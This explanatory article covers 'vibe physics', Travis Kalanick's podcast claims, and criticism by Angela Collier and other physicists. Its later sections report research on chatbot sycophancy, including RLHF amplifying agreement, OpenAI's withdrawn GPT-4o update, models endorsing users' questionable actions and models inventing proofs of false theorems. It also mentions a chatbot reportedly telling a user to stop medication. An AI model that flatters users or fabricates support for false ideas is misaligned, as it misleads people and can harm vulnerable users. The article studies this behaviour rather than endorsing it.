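# Angela Collier on "vibe physics": the criticism of new physics made by talking to chatbots

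## What is "vibe physics", and how did Angela Collier come to criticise it?

Vibe physics is the attempt to find new physics by talking to a chatbot. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Grok, lets people converse with a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and is then trained further to answer requests. Travis Kalanick, who co-founded Uber, used the phrase approvingly on a podcast in July 2025. Several physicists then used it as a criticism, including Angela Collier, an astrophysicist who makes long YouTube videos about physics, science communication and AI.

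### What Kalanick said

The podcast was *All-In*, on which a group of technology investors discuss the week's news. In the episode of 11 July 2025, *Grok 4 Wows, The Bitter Lesson, Elon’s Third Party, AI Browsers*, two of the regular hosts, Jason Calacanis and Chamath Palihapitiya, talked with Kalanick and the investor Keith Rabois. Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4 two days earlier. Palihapitiya wondered what investors should do in response, and Kalanick said that he would look for scientific breakthroughs, because of his own experience with chatbots. He said he is sometimes up at four or five in the morning, finds a quantum physics question on the website Quora, and follows it up with ChatGPT or Grok until he gets "to the edge of what's known", where he looks for something new. "I've gotten pretty damn close to some interesting breakthroughs just doing that," he said.

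He did not say what they were. He mentioned no equation, prediction or experiment, and nobody on the programme asked for one. He reasoned from his own case that if a "super amateur hour physics enthusiast" could get this far, PhD students and postdocs with the same tools ought to get much further. He had told Musk the same thing. He had been using an older version of Grok and correcting its mistakes as he went. He thought Grok 4 "could be this place where breakthroughs are actually happening".

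Calacanis asked the only sceptical question, which was whether the models were close to forming a novel theory or people were "kind of reading into it" while the software tried random things. Kalanick's answer was more guarded than the later mockery suggests. He said the models he had used could not come up with a new idea because they were "so wedded to what is known". When he proposed his own idea, getting the model to accept it was "like pulling a donkey", though it eventually responded that he had something. At that point, he said, "you have to double and triple check".

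The chatbot's resistance, which Kalanick saw as an attachment to conventional wisdom that a determined user has to overcome, may have been useful. Experiments have confirmed textbook quantum physics to great precision, so a chatbot that repeats the textbooks will usually be right when an amateur disagrees. If it then changes its answer after enough pushing, with no new calculation or measurement, the change reflects the pushing and isn't evidence about physics. Kalanick's advice to check again was sound, but he did not say how he had checked or whether anyone who knew the subject had checked too.

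The others were mostly more excited than he was. Palihapitiya imagined giving problems to models "fully divorced from having to learn on the known world". He suggested the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of viscous fluids. He said mathematicians lacked a basic proof about them, and that finding one might bring new propulsion systems, perhaps teleportation. But he also pointed out that engineers already design aeroplanes with these equations, so it is hard to see what the proof would add to propulsion. Rabois liked the speed, because a researcher who gets an instant response to each hypothesis will pursue it further. Kalanick said a hypothesis still needs a test in the physical world, so one would want to connect a real lab to the model.

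Kalanick said he was "doing the equivalent of vibe coding, except it's vibe physics". Vibe coding, a term the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy had coined that February, means writing software by telling a model what is wanted, with little or no reading of the code it produces. The physics blog post 4gravitons' *Microdosing Vibe Physics* (2025) judged the physics version "a lot less plausible", and remarked that some vibe coders do know how to code. Someone who cannot read code can also run a program to see whether it works, even if bugs and security holes stay hidden, but there is no such test for a paragraph about quantum gravity. Not everyone has used the phrase as an insult. Physics World, reporting a discussion at which two speakers predicted that AI may learn to ask good scientific questions within a decade, wondered whether vibe physics might arrive in the same period.

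### Mockery, and a "health check"

The press picked up the remark within days. Gizmodo's *Billionaires Convince Themselves AI Chatbots Are Close to Making New Scientific Discoveries* compared it with a similar story from Musk, who had asked Grok materials science questions whose answers, he believed, were not in any book or on the internet. The article suggested that Musk had mistaken the limit of his own understanding for the limit of science. In *The Former CEO of Uber Kind of Sounds Like He’s Losing It*, written for the website Futurism, Landymore pointed out that Kalanick was echoing Musk's sales pitch at the launch of Grok 4, when Musk promised that it would discover "new physics" within a few years. Landymore gave Kalanick credit for his caveats but objected that he treated the models' failings as something persistent prompting could fix.

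This coverage mixes two complaints. The first is that Kalanick had shown no sign of a discovery, which is plainly true of what he said on air. The second, which Gizmodo stated without qualification, is that no chatbot could ever make a discovery because it only strings likely words together. The second is much harder to defend than the first now that AI systems produce scientific results.

Gizmodo's *All-In Podcast Boys Poke Fun at Uber Founder’s ‘AI Psychosis’* reported that the *All-In* hosts returned to the subject on 15 August. "AI psychosis" is a media term, not a clinical one, for cases in which heavy chatbot use seems to worsen a person's delusions or other psychiatric symptoms. Calacanis opened the show by talking about people who get "one-shotted", slang for falling too deep into conversation with an AI, and offered Kalanick's physics as a possible example. Another host, David Friedberg,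 asked whether he meant that Kalanick had AI psychosis. "I'm saying we may need to do a health check," Calacanis answered. Palihapitiya blamed loneliness for the phenomenon. David Sacks, the fourth host, rejected the idea as a moral panic like the one over social media, asking, "What are we talking about here? People doing too much research?"

This was worthless as a diagnosis, and Calacanis may not have been entirely joking. The July episode shows only the enthusiasm of an amateur who has had some exciting nights. The cases behind the term are far more serious. Gizmodo cites one complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission about a user in the middle of a delusional breakdown who stopped taking medication because ChatGPT told him to. A chatbot's tendency to go along with the user might connect the episode to these cases, and that possibility follows from how developers build these systems.

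### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Training sets the billions of numbers used to compute those probabilities. The model predicts each next token in a stretch of real text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the correct token a little more probable. Doing this well across textbooks and research papers requires learning much of what they contain, so "it only predicts the next word" understates the result. But the text so far includes whatever the user has typed. If someone has spent an hour insisting that empty space is a fluid, many of the likely continuations will treat it as one.

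A model with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. One standard method uses human ratings. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second program learns from these choices to score answers, so that a wider gap between two scores means people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The score predicts raters' approval, so it reflects accuracy only as far as raters recognise and reward it. Raters do reward correct answers, but they may also reward answers that sound confident or agree with them. This led to concern about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers have since measured. Developers also train models on problems whose answers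 a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises and programming tasks. Flattery does not improve the results there, but a conversation about the foundations of quantum theory has no such check.

### Crackpots before chatbots

Strangers were sending physicists theories of everything long before anyone could write one with a chatbot. Physicists call the persistent senders crackpots, meaning people who hold to a theory that experts find worthless and who don't respond to correction. Not responding to correction is the more important part of the definition, since physicists often have wrong ideas too but drop them. The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote a Crackpot Index, a mock scoring system that awards points for habits such as comparing oneself to Einstein or Galileo. The label doesn't fit Kalanick well, because he called himself an amateur, recommended checking, and has put forward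 no theory for anyone to correct.

The opening of *Why “vibe physics” is the ultimate example of AI slop*, an essay by the astrophysicist Ethan Siegel that Pam (2025) reposted, helps explain why people try this with physics in particular. Siegel writes that physics is the most fundamental of the sciences and that "wild, even heretical ideas" have often driven it forward. So physics offers the chance to explain everything, and its history seems to favour people with heretical ideas. Popular books add to the temptation because they explain the subject in words and pictures, so a reader can feel close to the frontier without being able to calculate anything there.

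Until recently, crackpots also had to write their own papers, which made the papers easy to recognise. In *Various and Sundry*, a post that links to Siegel's essay and to the story about Kalanick, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University who blogs about theoretical physics, guessed that language models would be much better than the usual crackpots at producing worthless papers. He thought these might be hard to tell from a lot of what theorists already post online. Woit is a long-standing critic of string theory, and the remark is partly a dig at the profession. Such papers had already appeared in mathematics, where Daniel Litt, a mathematician, had noticed a batch of worthless papers generated by language models on the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and pointed to four from a single month.

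### Angela Collier

Collier had discussed crackpots before chatbots were involved. In a comment under another of Woit's posts, *string theory lied to us and now science communication is hard*, Baez recalled an earlier video in which Collier used the Crackpot Index as "archaic evidence" that physics cranks have always been the same. Baez most liked Collier's answer to the inevitable question of what happens if one of them is right.

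Collier trained in astrophysics. Collier (2021), a curriculum vitae, lists a first degree in physics and mathematics from Morehead State University in 2012 and a doctorate in physics from the University of Kentucky in 2019, followed by a research post at JILA, an institute at the University of Colorado Boulder. The doctoral thesis examined the role of angular momentum, the quantity of rotation, in the interactions between disk galaxies and their dark matter halos, the huge invisible envelopes of matter that surround galaxies. Collier continued this research at Boulder, where JILA (2021) describes a paper by Collier and the astrophysicist Ann-Marie Madigan on how a halo can change a galaxy's evolution by interacting with the galaxy's stars. Much of this work is computational and far from the quantum physics that Kalanick was discussing, but it means Collier knows first-hand what it takes to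 produce a result in theoretical physics.

The YouTube channel made Collier known outside astrophysics. Clark and Ward say in *like Angela Collier*, an episode of a podcast about making science videos, that the channel covers physics, science communication and AI. Chris Thomson, writing for the Perimeter Institute, a Canadian centre for theoretical physics, describes videos of 20 minutes to two hours in which Collier talks straight to the camera with a dry sense of humour and calls out junk science "without hesitation". In the string theory video that gave Woit's post its title, Collier plays a video game while explaining how physicists oversold the theory to the public. Woit called the video "as hilarious as it is brilliant". Baez enjoyed it too, but noticed a mistake about the history of the pion, a subatomic particle.

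Collier often returns to the question of who deserves their reputation. In a December 2024 video, summarised in the MetaFilter post *The Greatest Showman* (2024), Collier criticises the legend of the physicist Richard Feynman and argues that the stories he told about himself were almost certainly invented. In another, on Lord Kelvin's dismissal of flying machines, Collier ultimately defends Kelvin but warns, in Thomson's summary, against expecting experts in narrow fields to know everything about everything. Another is titled "billionaires want you to know they could have done physics". Several more concern AI, including "AI does not exist but it will ruin everything anyway" and "there is nothing new here", which discusses a *New Scientist* article on whether Google's AI research assistant could give scientists "superpowers".

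Collier's channel had already covered crackpots, billionaires and AI, so Kalanick's remarks were an obvious target. Her 2025 video about them is titled "vibe physics". *For your consideration*, a list of recommended viewing on a website of Old Dominion University in Virginia, includes a passage, apparently quoted from the video, about people who resent the respect that experts get and believe a chatbot has given them the same skills. According to the passage, they don't even need to learn calculus and only have to "pull the LLM like a donkey".

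## What does Collier argue?

Behind Collier's complaint in that passage is an argument about evidence, which critics of vibe physics put together between them in the summer of 2025:

1. A chatbot tends to praise the user's idea, or to accept it after enough pushing, whether or not the idea is any good.
2. The text it produces sounds like physics, with the right vocabulary, plausible equations and references to papers.
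3. A user without training in physics cannot tell whether that text is sound.
4. Such a user will therefore feel close to a discovery whether or not there is one.

Conclusion: the user's confidence is no evidence of a discovery.

It is hard to know how much of this argument is Collier's own, because few people have written about the contents of the video. The passage that *For your consideration* seems to quote covers the user's lack of training and the pushing, but not the praise or how convincing the text is. Collier may well make both of those points in the video, but the written support for them comes from other people.

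A commenter on 4gravitons' post had spent six months doing vibe physics with ChatGPT and Grok 3. The commenter liked the method and recommended it for brainstorming, but reported receiving praise for every idea ("brilliant, evocative, edgy") before any evaluation of it. The commenter found this addictive and warned that it gives a "false sense of accomplishment". This is one person's experience, so it can't show how common the problem is.

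The step from the premises to the conclusion is a matter of probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can be written as:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the idea is right ÷ chance of the evidence if it is wrong)

Here the evidence is that the user feels convinced. Suppose one amateur theory in a million is right, and a chatbot leaves 90% of users convinced whether their theories are right or wrong. The ratio in brackets is 1, so the odds stay at about one in a million. If the chatbot still convinced 90% of the users whose ideas were right but only 45% of those whose ideas were wrong, the ratio would be 2 and the odds about two in a million. To make a discovery more likely than not, the user needs a test that wrong ideas almost never pass. This is why physicists ask for a precise prediction that would be very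 unlikely to come true if the theory were false.

This conclusion applies only to people who rely on the feeling. If a competent person checked two or three times, as Kalanick recommended, the results of those checks would be the evidence. The conclusion also leaves open whether the idea is wrong and whether a chatbot could ever help someone find a right one.

Collier's argument does not depend on the remark about resentment, which also fits some users badly. The vibe physicist in the comments advised others to learn some physics and to question their ideas with people as well as chatbots. They worried that nobody would take papers co-authored by ChatGPT and Grok 3 seriously, and asked for a mentor. None of that sounds like contempt for experts, yet this user has the same difficulty telling a good idea from a flattering reply.

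### Billionaires and cranks

Collier had already discussed why people want to pass for physicists in an earlier video, "billionaires want you to know they could have done physics". maken8 (2025) wrote about that video in *Billionaires Could be a Rare Breed of Physicist*, six months before Kalanick's podcast appearance. By maken8's account, Collier argues that billionaires exploit people and still want the public to find them smart and relatable. Collier also criticizes John Galt, the hero of Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, and explains why nobody could be a lone genius who gets rich without workers. maken8 agrees with Collier that billionaires should go back to college, and adds that studying physics step by step would show them how hard their employees' work is.

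maken8 takes the other side on the main question, half in jest, and calls billionaires physicists "with more guts". More seriously, maken8 asks whether physicists and engineers who succeed under Musk, who has no doctorate, can say that he is bad at physics. Perhaps they can't, but the example doesn't support vibe physics. Trained people check the calculations for a rocket booster before it flies, and the flight shows whether it works. Someone asking Grok about quantum mechanics has no engineers to check the answers and no physical test of them.

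Landymore stressed that Kalanick was "a mere college dropout". Collier had already argued in "harvard & aliens & crackpots: a disambiguation of Avi Loeb" that people with degrees can also fall for fringe ideas. According to *This isn't the video where she calls Steven Pinker a dick* (2024), a review on the statistics blog Observational Epidemiology, the first half of the video is about why intelligent and accomplished people become obsessed with such ideas. Collier's example is Francis Perey, a nuclear physicist who came to believe that he had disproved Bell's theorem. The theorem shows that no theory can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics if its particles have fixed properties from the start and cannot influence one another faster than light. Experiments have repeatedly agreed with quantum mechanics.

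Collier contrasts Perey with Luis Alvarez, a Nobel-winning particle physicist who investigated the Kennedy assassination, the pyramids and the death of the dinosaurs. These are favourite subjects of cranks, but Observational Epidemiology notes that working on them greatly improved Alvarez's reputation. This may be because measurements could have disproved his odd ideas about the pyramids and the dinosaurs. To look for hidden chambers in the pyramid of Khafre, he and his colleagues put detectors under it to count muons, particles from cosmic rays that can pass through a lot of rock. More muons would have come through wherever there was a cavity. The team found no sign of a chamber in the part it scanned, and published that result. On the dinosaurs, Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, worked with two chemists who measured a surplus of iridium in clay from the time of the extinction. Iridium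 is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid had struck. Other scientists could test this by looking for the same surplus elsewhere.

The second half of the video is about Avi Loeb, a Harvard astrophysicist known for arguing that some objects from outside the solar system may be alien technology. The reviewer thinks Loeb has gone from leading astrophysicist to crank, and credits Collier with some damaging details. The video complicates the later argument about vibe physics, because Perey certainly knew calculus and no chatbot had flattered him. Amateurs can't check a chatbot's physics because they lack the training, but trained people may also stop checking once they become attached to an idea. Collier's contrast between Perey and Alvarez therefore seems a better guide than the jibe about calculus, because it concerns how people treat their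 own ideas.

### Trusting the tool

Collier's objection to AI is narrower than the title of the 2023 video "AI does not exist but it will ruin everything anyway" might suggest. The description under the video in *For your consideration* calls AI tools "helpful and cool as long as you know their limitations". It also warns that developers build them on biased data, that the results will therefore be biased, and that nobody should use AI to make decisions. One of Collier's examples is a system for diagnosing skin conditions, which can look different on different skin colours. A system trained mostly on photographs of white patients may misdiagnose black patients, who are harmed if a doctor relies on its answer.

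In vibe physics, too, the user relies on a machine's judgment, in this case a chatbot's view of whether an idea is any good. But the bias has a different source. The diagnostic system makes the same errors whoever uses it, because they come from the photographs it learned from, while a flattering chatbot leans towards whatever its user already believes. The chatbot's errors are therefore harder to notice, because the wrong answer is one the user wanted to hear.

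In 2026 Collier made a video about a *Nature* column by Marcel Bucher, a professor of plant sciences at the University of Cologne, who had lost two years of academic work after switching off a setting in ChatGPT. According to Futurism, the losses included grant applications, revisions of publications, lectures and exams. The video is titled "this is what 2 years of chatgpt does to your brain", and a line quoted beneath it calls the column "the perfect encapsulation" of how daily chatbot use "destroys your brain". That claim goes well beyond the evidence. Bucher had trusted a company's product to store his work and had saved copies of only part of it, a mistake people made with laptops long before ChatGPT. The column shows how much of a professor's routine work can come to depend on a chatbot, but it provides no evidence of damage to anyone's thinking.

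### A data scientist's reply

The most detailed criticism of Collier on AI is about the 2023 video. It is *Response to Dr. Collier on AI*, published on Freethought Blogs by a data scientist who writes the blog A Trivial Knot. The data scientist agrees with Collier that AI "does not exist" in the sense the public gives the term, a machine that can learn and do many tasks as a person would. In research, the term covers far more, including even a program that plays tic-tac-toe with a hand-written strategy. The data scientist adds that people in the industry use the word just as loosely as the public because it helps with marketing. This matters for vibe physics because someone who imagines that a chatbot has a humanlike mind will mistake its agreement for a colleague's.

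The most damaging objection is to Collier's claim that US banks must have a human check each mortgage application, for which she had shown an excerpt from a regulator's press release. The data scientist, who works in that industry, called this "completely untrue". Lenders must explain why they turned someone down, but they may use a statistical model to decide, and many established methods don't have a human decide individual cases. Human underwriters can also discriminate or give inaccurate explanations. The data scientist also thought an algorithm was very unlikely to deny someone a bank account by confusing them with an earlier fraudster of the same name, as Collier had imagined.

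The mistake undermines the rule that AI should not make decisions. The data scientist argues that models can sometimes decide loans better and more fairly than people, and if so, the rule is too broad. The mistake does little to weaken the case against vibe physics, because lending is outside Collier's field and physics is much closer to it. The data scientist saw the irony of having discovered Collier through a video on "Gell-Mann amnesia", the habit of noticing a commentator's errors on a subject one knows and then trusting the same commentator on everything else.

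Collier had predicted that some companies would replace workers with AI, find it inadequate, and hire people back on worse terms. The data scientist found this plausible but overconfident, and argued that machine learning has great difficulty surpassing experts unless it has large amounts of "unambiguous ground truth", meaning cases where the right answer is beyond dispute. For example, a program can verify checkmate, and a lender finds out whether the borrower repaid. ChatGPT has no such standard for most of what it writes, so the data scientist did not expect it to surpass human experts.

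This objection is the most relevant to the 2025 argument and mostly supports it. A conversation about what quantum mechanics really means has no clear test of success like checkmate in chess. But the same reasoning implies that AI could become very good at the parts of physics and mathematics where a computer can verify the answer, so Collier's argument should be weaker there.

The data scientist also pointed out that people share many of the failings Collier finds in AI. Collier describes a program that has learned to recognise cats, including glass sculptures of cats, and then mistakes a glass beaker for one. The data scientist thinks people make similar mistakes all the time, because they too learn most concepts from examples. A defender of vibe physics could similarly argue that friends flatter, and that crackpots came up with theories without chatbots. Both points are true, but a chatbot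 will discuss a theory every night for six months, while a friend eventually gets tired of it and changes the subject.

The data scientist's other two objections have little to do with physics. Collier had complained about having to look at bad AI art, and the data scientist answered that much of it is made by hobbyists, who have no obligation to please anyone. Collier had also objected to training on material from the internet, giving the example of software that writes a song in the style of Prince. The data scientist replied that human musicians also learn by imitation, though accidental plagiarism is a legitimate worry. The defence of bad art would not work for bad physics papers, because a referee has to go through the calculation and can't just scroll past it like an ugly picture.

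### Siegel, 4gravitons and Woit

Three other writers took up vibe physics within weeks of Kalanick's remarks. Ethan Siegel's essay was out by 30 July 2025, when Pam reposted its opening. Siegel stresses that physics is quantitative and predicts "how much" of an effect an interaction will cause. A conversation in words rarely produces such a figure. An amateur who thinks empty space is a fluid, for example, still has to calculate how much it would slow a planet down before anyone can compare the idea with a measurement.

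Siegel goes further than Collier's recorded remarks by blaming the software as well as the user. He cites an experiment in which a model learned to predict orbits without learning the law of gravity. His claim is riskier than hers because it depends on what a particular kind of model can learn, and it may not hold for a better model.

The physicist who writes 4gravitons is more sympathetic to vibes than either of them, and argues that physics has always relied on unreliable intuition. Long before chatbots, scientists had software for proving theorems, statistical rules for weighing evidence, and simulations of many physical systems. In principle, someone could have written a program to test every possible model against all the data, but it would have taken far too long to run. Physicists made the problem manageable by guessing. They consider models like the ones they know, look at the evidence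 that puzzles their colleagues, and calculate only what they expect to matter, based on experience.

In August 2025 the blogger thought humans were still better at this, for two reasons. An expert's intuition comes from years on one type of problem, whereas a chatbot is trained on all of human language. Experts also seem to check their ideas much more often, dropping many after a few words or before putting them into words at all, while a chatbot writes whole paragraphs before evaluating them. The blogger admits the second reason is a guess based on how thinking feels. With larger data centres, companies might get chatbots to check their ideas more often, "and then maybe AI will be able to do vibe physics".

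Even then, the blogger argues, people would have the roles reversed. They supply the vibes and expect the AI to check them, although it is best at generating loose associations and worst at checking. It has to use other software to check most mathematics properly, and "you could have just used that software". Kalanick's account of pushing a model towards his own idea fits this description well, except that he advises checking afterwards.

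This is the most useful addition to Collier's case, because it tells people what to change. Parts of it have dated. A 2026 post on 4 gravitons reports that Claude Science, an AI system for research, can carry out a difficult but known procedure in theoretical physics without much guidance, for about $1,000. The remark about other software was also hasty, since few amateurs could translate an idea into the formal language that theorem-proving software needs, and an AI that does this for them helps. But the checker has to be free to reject the idea. The vibe physicist in the comments had one chatbot review another's papers, which is better than nothing, but models trained on similar text and human ratings may well make the same mistakes.

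Collier mocks amateurs who think they sound like physicists, while Peter Woit is concerned about the profession. In *Various and Sundry*, he guesses that chatbots' papers are hard to tell from many that physicists post online. If he is right, untrained users are no longer the only people who have difficulty telling good physics from bad.

Kevin Zhou, a physicist who commented on the post, explained how this happens in his field, precision experiments that might detect new kinds of very light particles. A proposal for such an experiment has to start from a theory and work out the signal in a real detector full of interacting electrons and nuclei. Leaving out an effect such as shielding can make the signal look far stronger than it would be. The author also has to anticipate sources of noise that appear only when equipment runs in a new regime. Journals often miss these errors, because an experimentalist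 refereeing the paper may not catch a mistake in the theory, and a theorist may not know about the noise. Bad proposals like these existed before chatbots, but Zhou thinks AI lets many more people mass-produce them. Elsewhere he had estimated that one or two nonsensical papers appear each day in his area of particle physics.

Zhou's account also limits Woit's claim. Unlike an amateur, a specialist can still tell that the paper is wrong by doing the calculation, but this takes time, and papers now arrive faster than specialists can check them. Zhou expects established groups to respond by reading only the work of a few peers. An honest newcomer with a good idea would then find it even harder to get anyone to read it. Zhou also fears that governments may eventually pay for experiments that cannot work.

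Woit had warmly recommended Collier's video on string theory, and both think poorly of how theorists have sold their work to the public. He is more pessimistic than she is about where this leads. Under a later post, *Theoretical Physics Slop*, he told a commenter that he did not expect the flood of AI papers to force journals to separate the worthwhile from the worthless, and that it would more likely "finish off the field for good".

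## Do chatbots flatter their users and write convincing nonsense?

Critics of vibe physics assume that chatbots approve of bad ideas and can make them look like good physics. When researchers measured these problems, 2025 models did badly on both, though they resisted false beliefs more often than the mockery of Kalanick would suggest.

### How approval turns into agreement

Researchers call the program that scores answers during training on human ratings a reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on its scores makes a language model more sycophantic. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the method.) What matters is how raters choose between an answer that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. If they tend to prefer agreement, the reward model learns to score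 it higher, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely:

chance after training ∝ chance before training × e^(β × score)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Some invented numbers show how a slight preference can grow. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2. In the standard version of the method, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of those odds, so training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that used to agree with the false belief 30% of the time would then agree about 39% of the time. Training with β = 3 multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times, so the model would agree 59% of the time. But a model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would still agree only about 3% of the time, even with β = 3. This may be why Kalanick found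 chatbots stubborn about established physics. The user's opinion can have more influence on a speculative question, where the model has no firm answer.

Raters might prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias will be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer.

They also checked how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions, and correction for the rest. The researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several replies to each question. Where agreement had scored higher, the chosen reply agreed with the user more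 often as the number of replies grew. Where correction had scored higher, the chosen reply became more truthful. So training on approval can also teach a model to correct people. Companies' own reward models may behave differently, and a factual question is much easier to rate than a theory of quantum gravity.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

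OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a longer account. It said the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The people pressing the buttons had usually written the questions too, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement makes the bias worse.

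User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead without testing for sycophancy, which was not part of its release process. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

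This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and outsiders can't separate the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes. The admission that OpenAI overruled its testers is more convincing, since it makes the company look bad. But the episode concerns one unusually bad update, so we can't infer from it how much an ordinary chatbot flatters people.

### Approval from models and from people

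In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. They used another language model to classify whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

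The researchers drew 2,000 of these cases from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time, which is a high rate for such cases. It does not show a 51-point gap between machines and ordinary people, though, because the researchers selected the posts for their unfavourable human verdicts, and some of those verdicts may have been harsh.

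Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again. In another experiment, telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person did not reduce its influence.

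None of these experiments involved physics, and a chatbot might flatter someone who wants comfort after a quarrel more than someone who wants an equation checked. Still, the experiments make it plausible that an amateur will put more trust in a chatbot that praises their theory than in one that doesn't.

### Proofs of false theorems

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because a false theorem has no valid proof. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used a language model to turn more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements. One original problem, for example, was to find the difference between the largest and smallest hexagons that can be drawn through six given points. In the altered version, the task is to prove that the difference equals a wrong value. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad reviewed the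 altered problems and removed any that were meaningless or too obviously false, which left 504.

The researchers then asked ten models to prove these statements. They counted a reply as sycophantic if the model missed the flaw and made up a proof. GPT-5 did best, but still made up proofs for 29% of the false statements. The rate was 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Grok 4, the model Kalanick hoped would produce breakthroughs, made up proofs for 43.4%. A language model graded the replies, and its verdicts matched human ones on 95% of a sample of 250.

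On the problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it could not. So many of the bad proofs probably came from a lack of ability rather than from flattery, though the user gets a false proof either way. The higher rate on problems the model can't solve is especially bad for vibe physics, because anyone looking for new physics is asking about problems that nobody has solved.

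In another version of the test, the researchers made it look as if the model had proposed the false theorem itself, and the rate of false proofs rose by as much as 15.6%. This problem may be common in long conversations with a chatbot, as the user and the model build on each other's suggestions until neither is checking them.

Models produced fewer false proofs when asked to check the statement before proving it. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate dropped by about 34 points, though no model stopped producing false proofs altogether. Asking models how confident they were helped much less. Amateurs can also ask a model to check the statement first, but they still need to recognise when the check hasn't worked.

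BrokenMath may overstate or understate the problem for vibe physics. Its false statements are deliberately hard to spot, and a model might find the errors in a typical crackpot theory more easily. But competition problems are short and precise, while a vibe physicist's idea may be too vague to refute. The 29% rate is also for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so it doesn't describe today's models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a harder successor, BrokenArXiv, which alters claims from recent research papers until they are false and asks models to prove them. It is updated regularly, so it can test newer models on research mathematics. The Decoder reported on SOOHAK, another 2026 test, in which models still confidently answered problems that have no solution. The best score on its hardest solvable problems was 30%, by Gemini 3 Pro, a later model than any in BrokenMath.

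### Predicting orbits without gravity

Siegel's essay on vibe physics relied instead on an experiment by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025). In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then gave it examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it to predict the remaining forces. If it had learned Newton's mechanics from the orbits, a few examples should have been enough.

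Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They applied it to the model's force predictions for five groups of solar systems and got a different formula for each group. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they ran the same search on predictions made from the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

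This model was trained only on lists of coordinates. It was not a chatbot, and its training data included no physics books. Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the test on three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the predictions were poor. But they gave each model only ten known values per solar system and did not tell it that the values were forces, so the result is little evidence of how well these models can use a law that appears thousands of times in their training data.

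A follow-up weakens the broader conclusion that such software can only imitate patterns. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate labels, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead, and added small errors during training so that the model learned to recover from its own mistakes. When given the last 100 positions, the model calculated the shape of each ellipse, much as Kepler had. When given only the last two, its internal calculations contained the Newtonian force almost exactly.

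The version that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so accuracy alone couldn't show which model had learned the force. Siegel was right about that, but wrong to claim that this kind of model cannot learn a physical law. Still, the researchers had to know about the force to look for it, and the model never produced an equation. The false proofs are more relevant evidence for someone reading a chatbot's physics.

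### Allan Brooks

The case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, involved both flattery and nonsense. Hill and Freedman (2025) investigated it for the *New York Times* in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens*. Brooks was 47 and had no history of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for years for everyday questions. One, according to Michigan Public (2026), was whether his dog would die from eating shepherd's pie. In May 2025 he asked it about pi.

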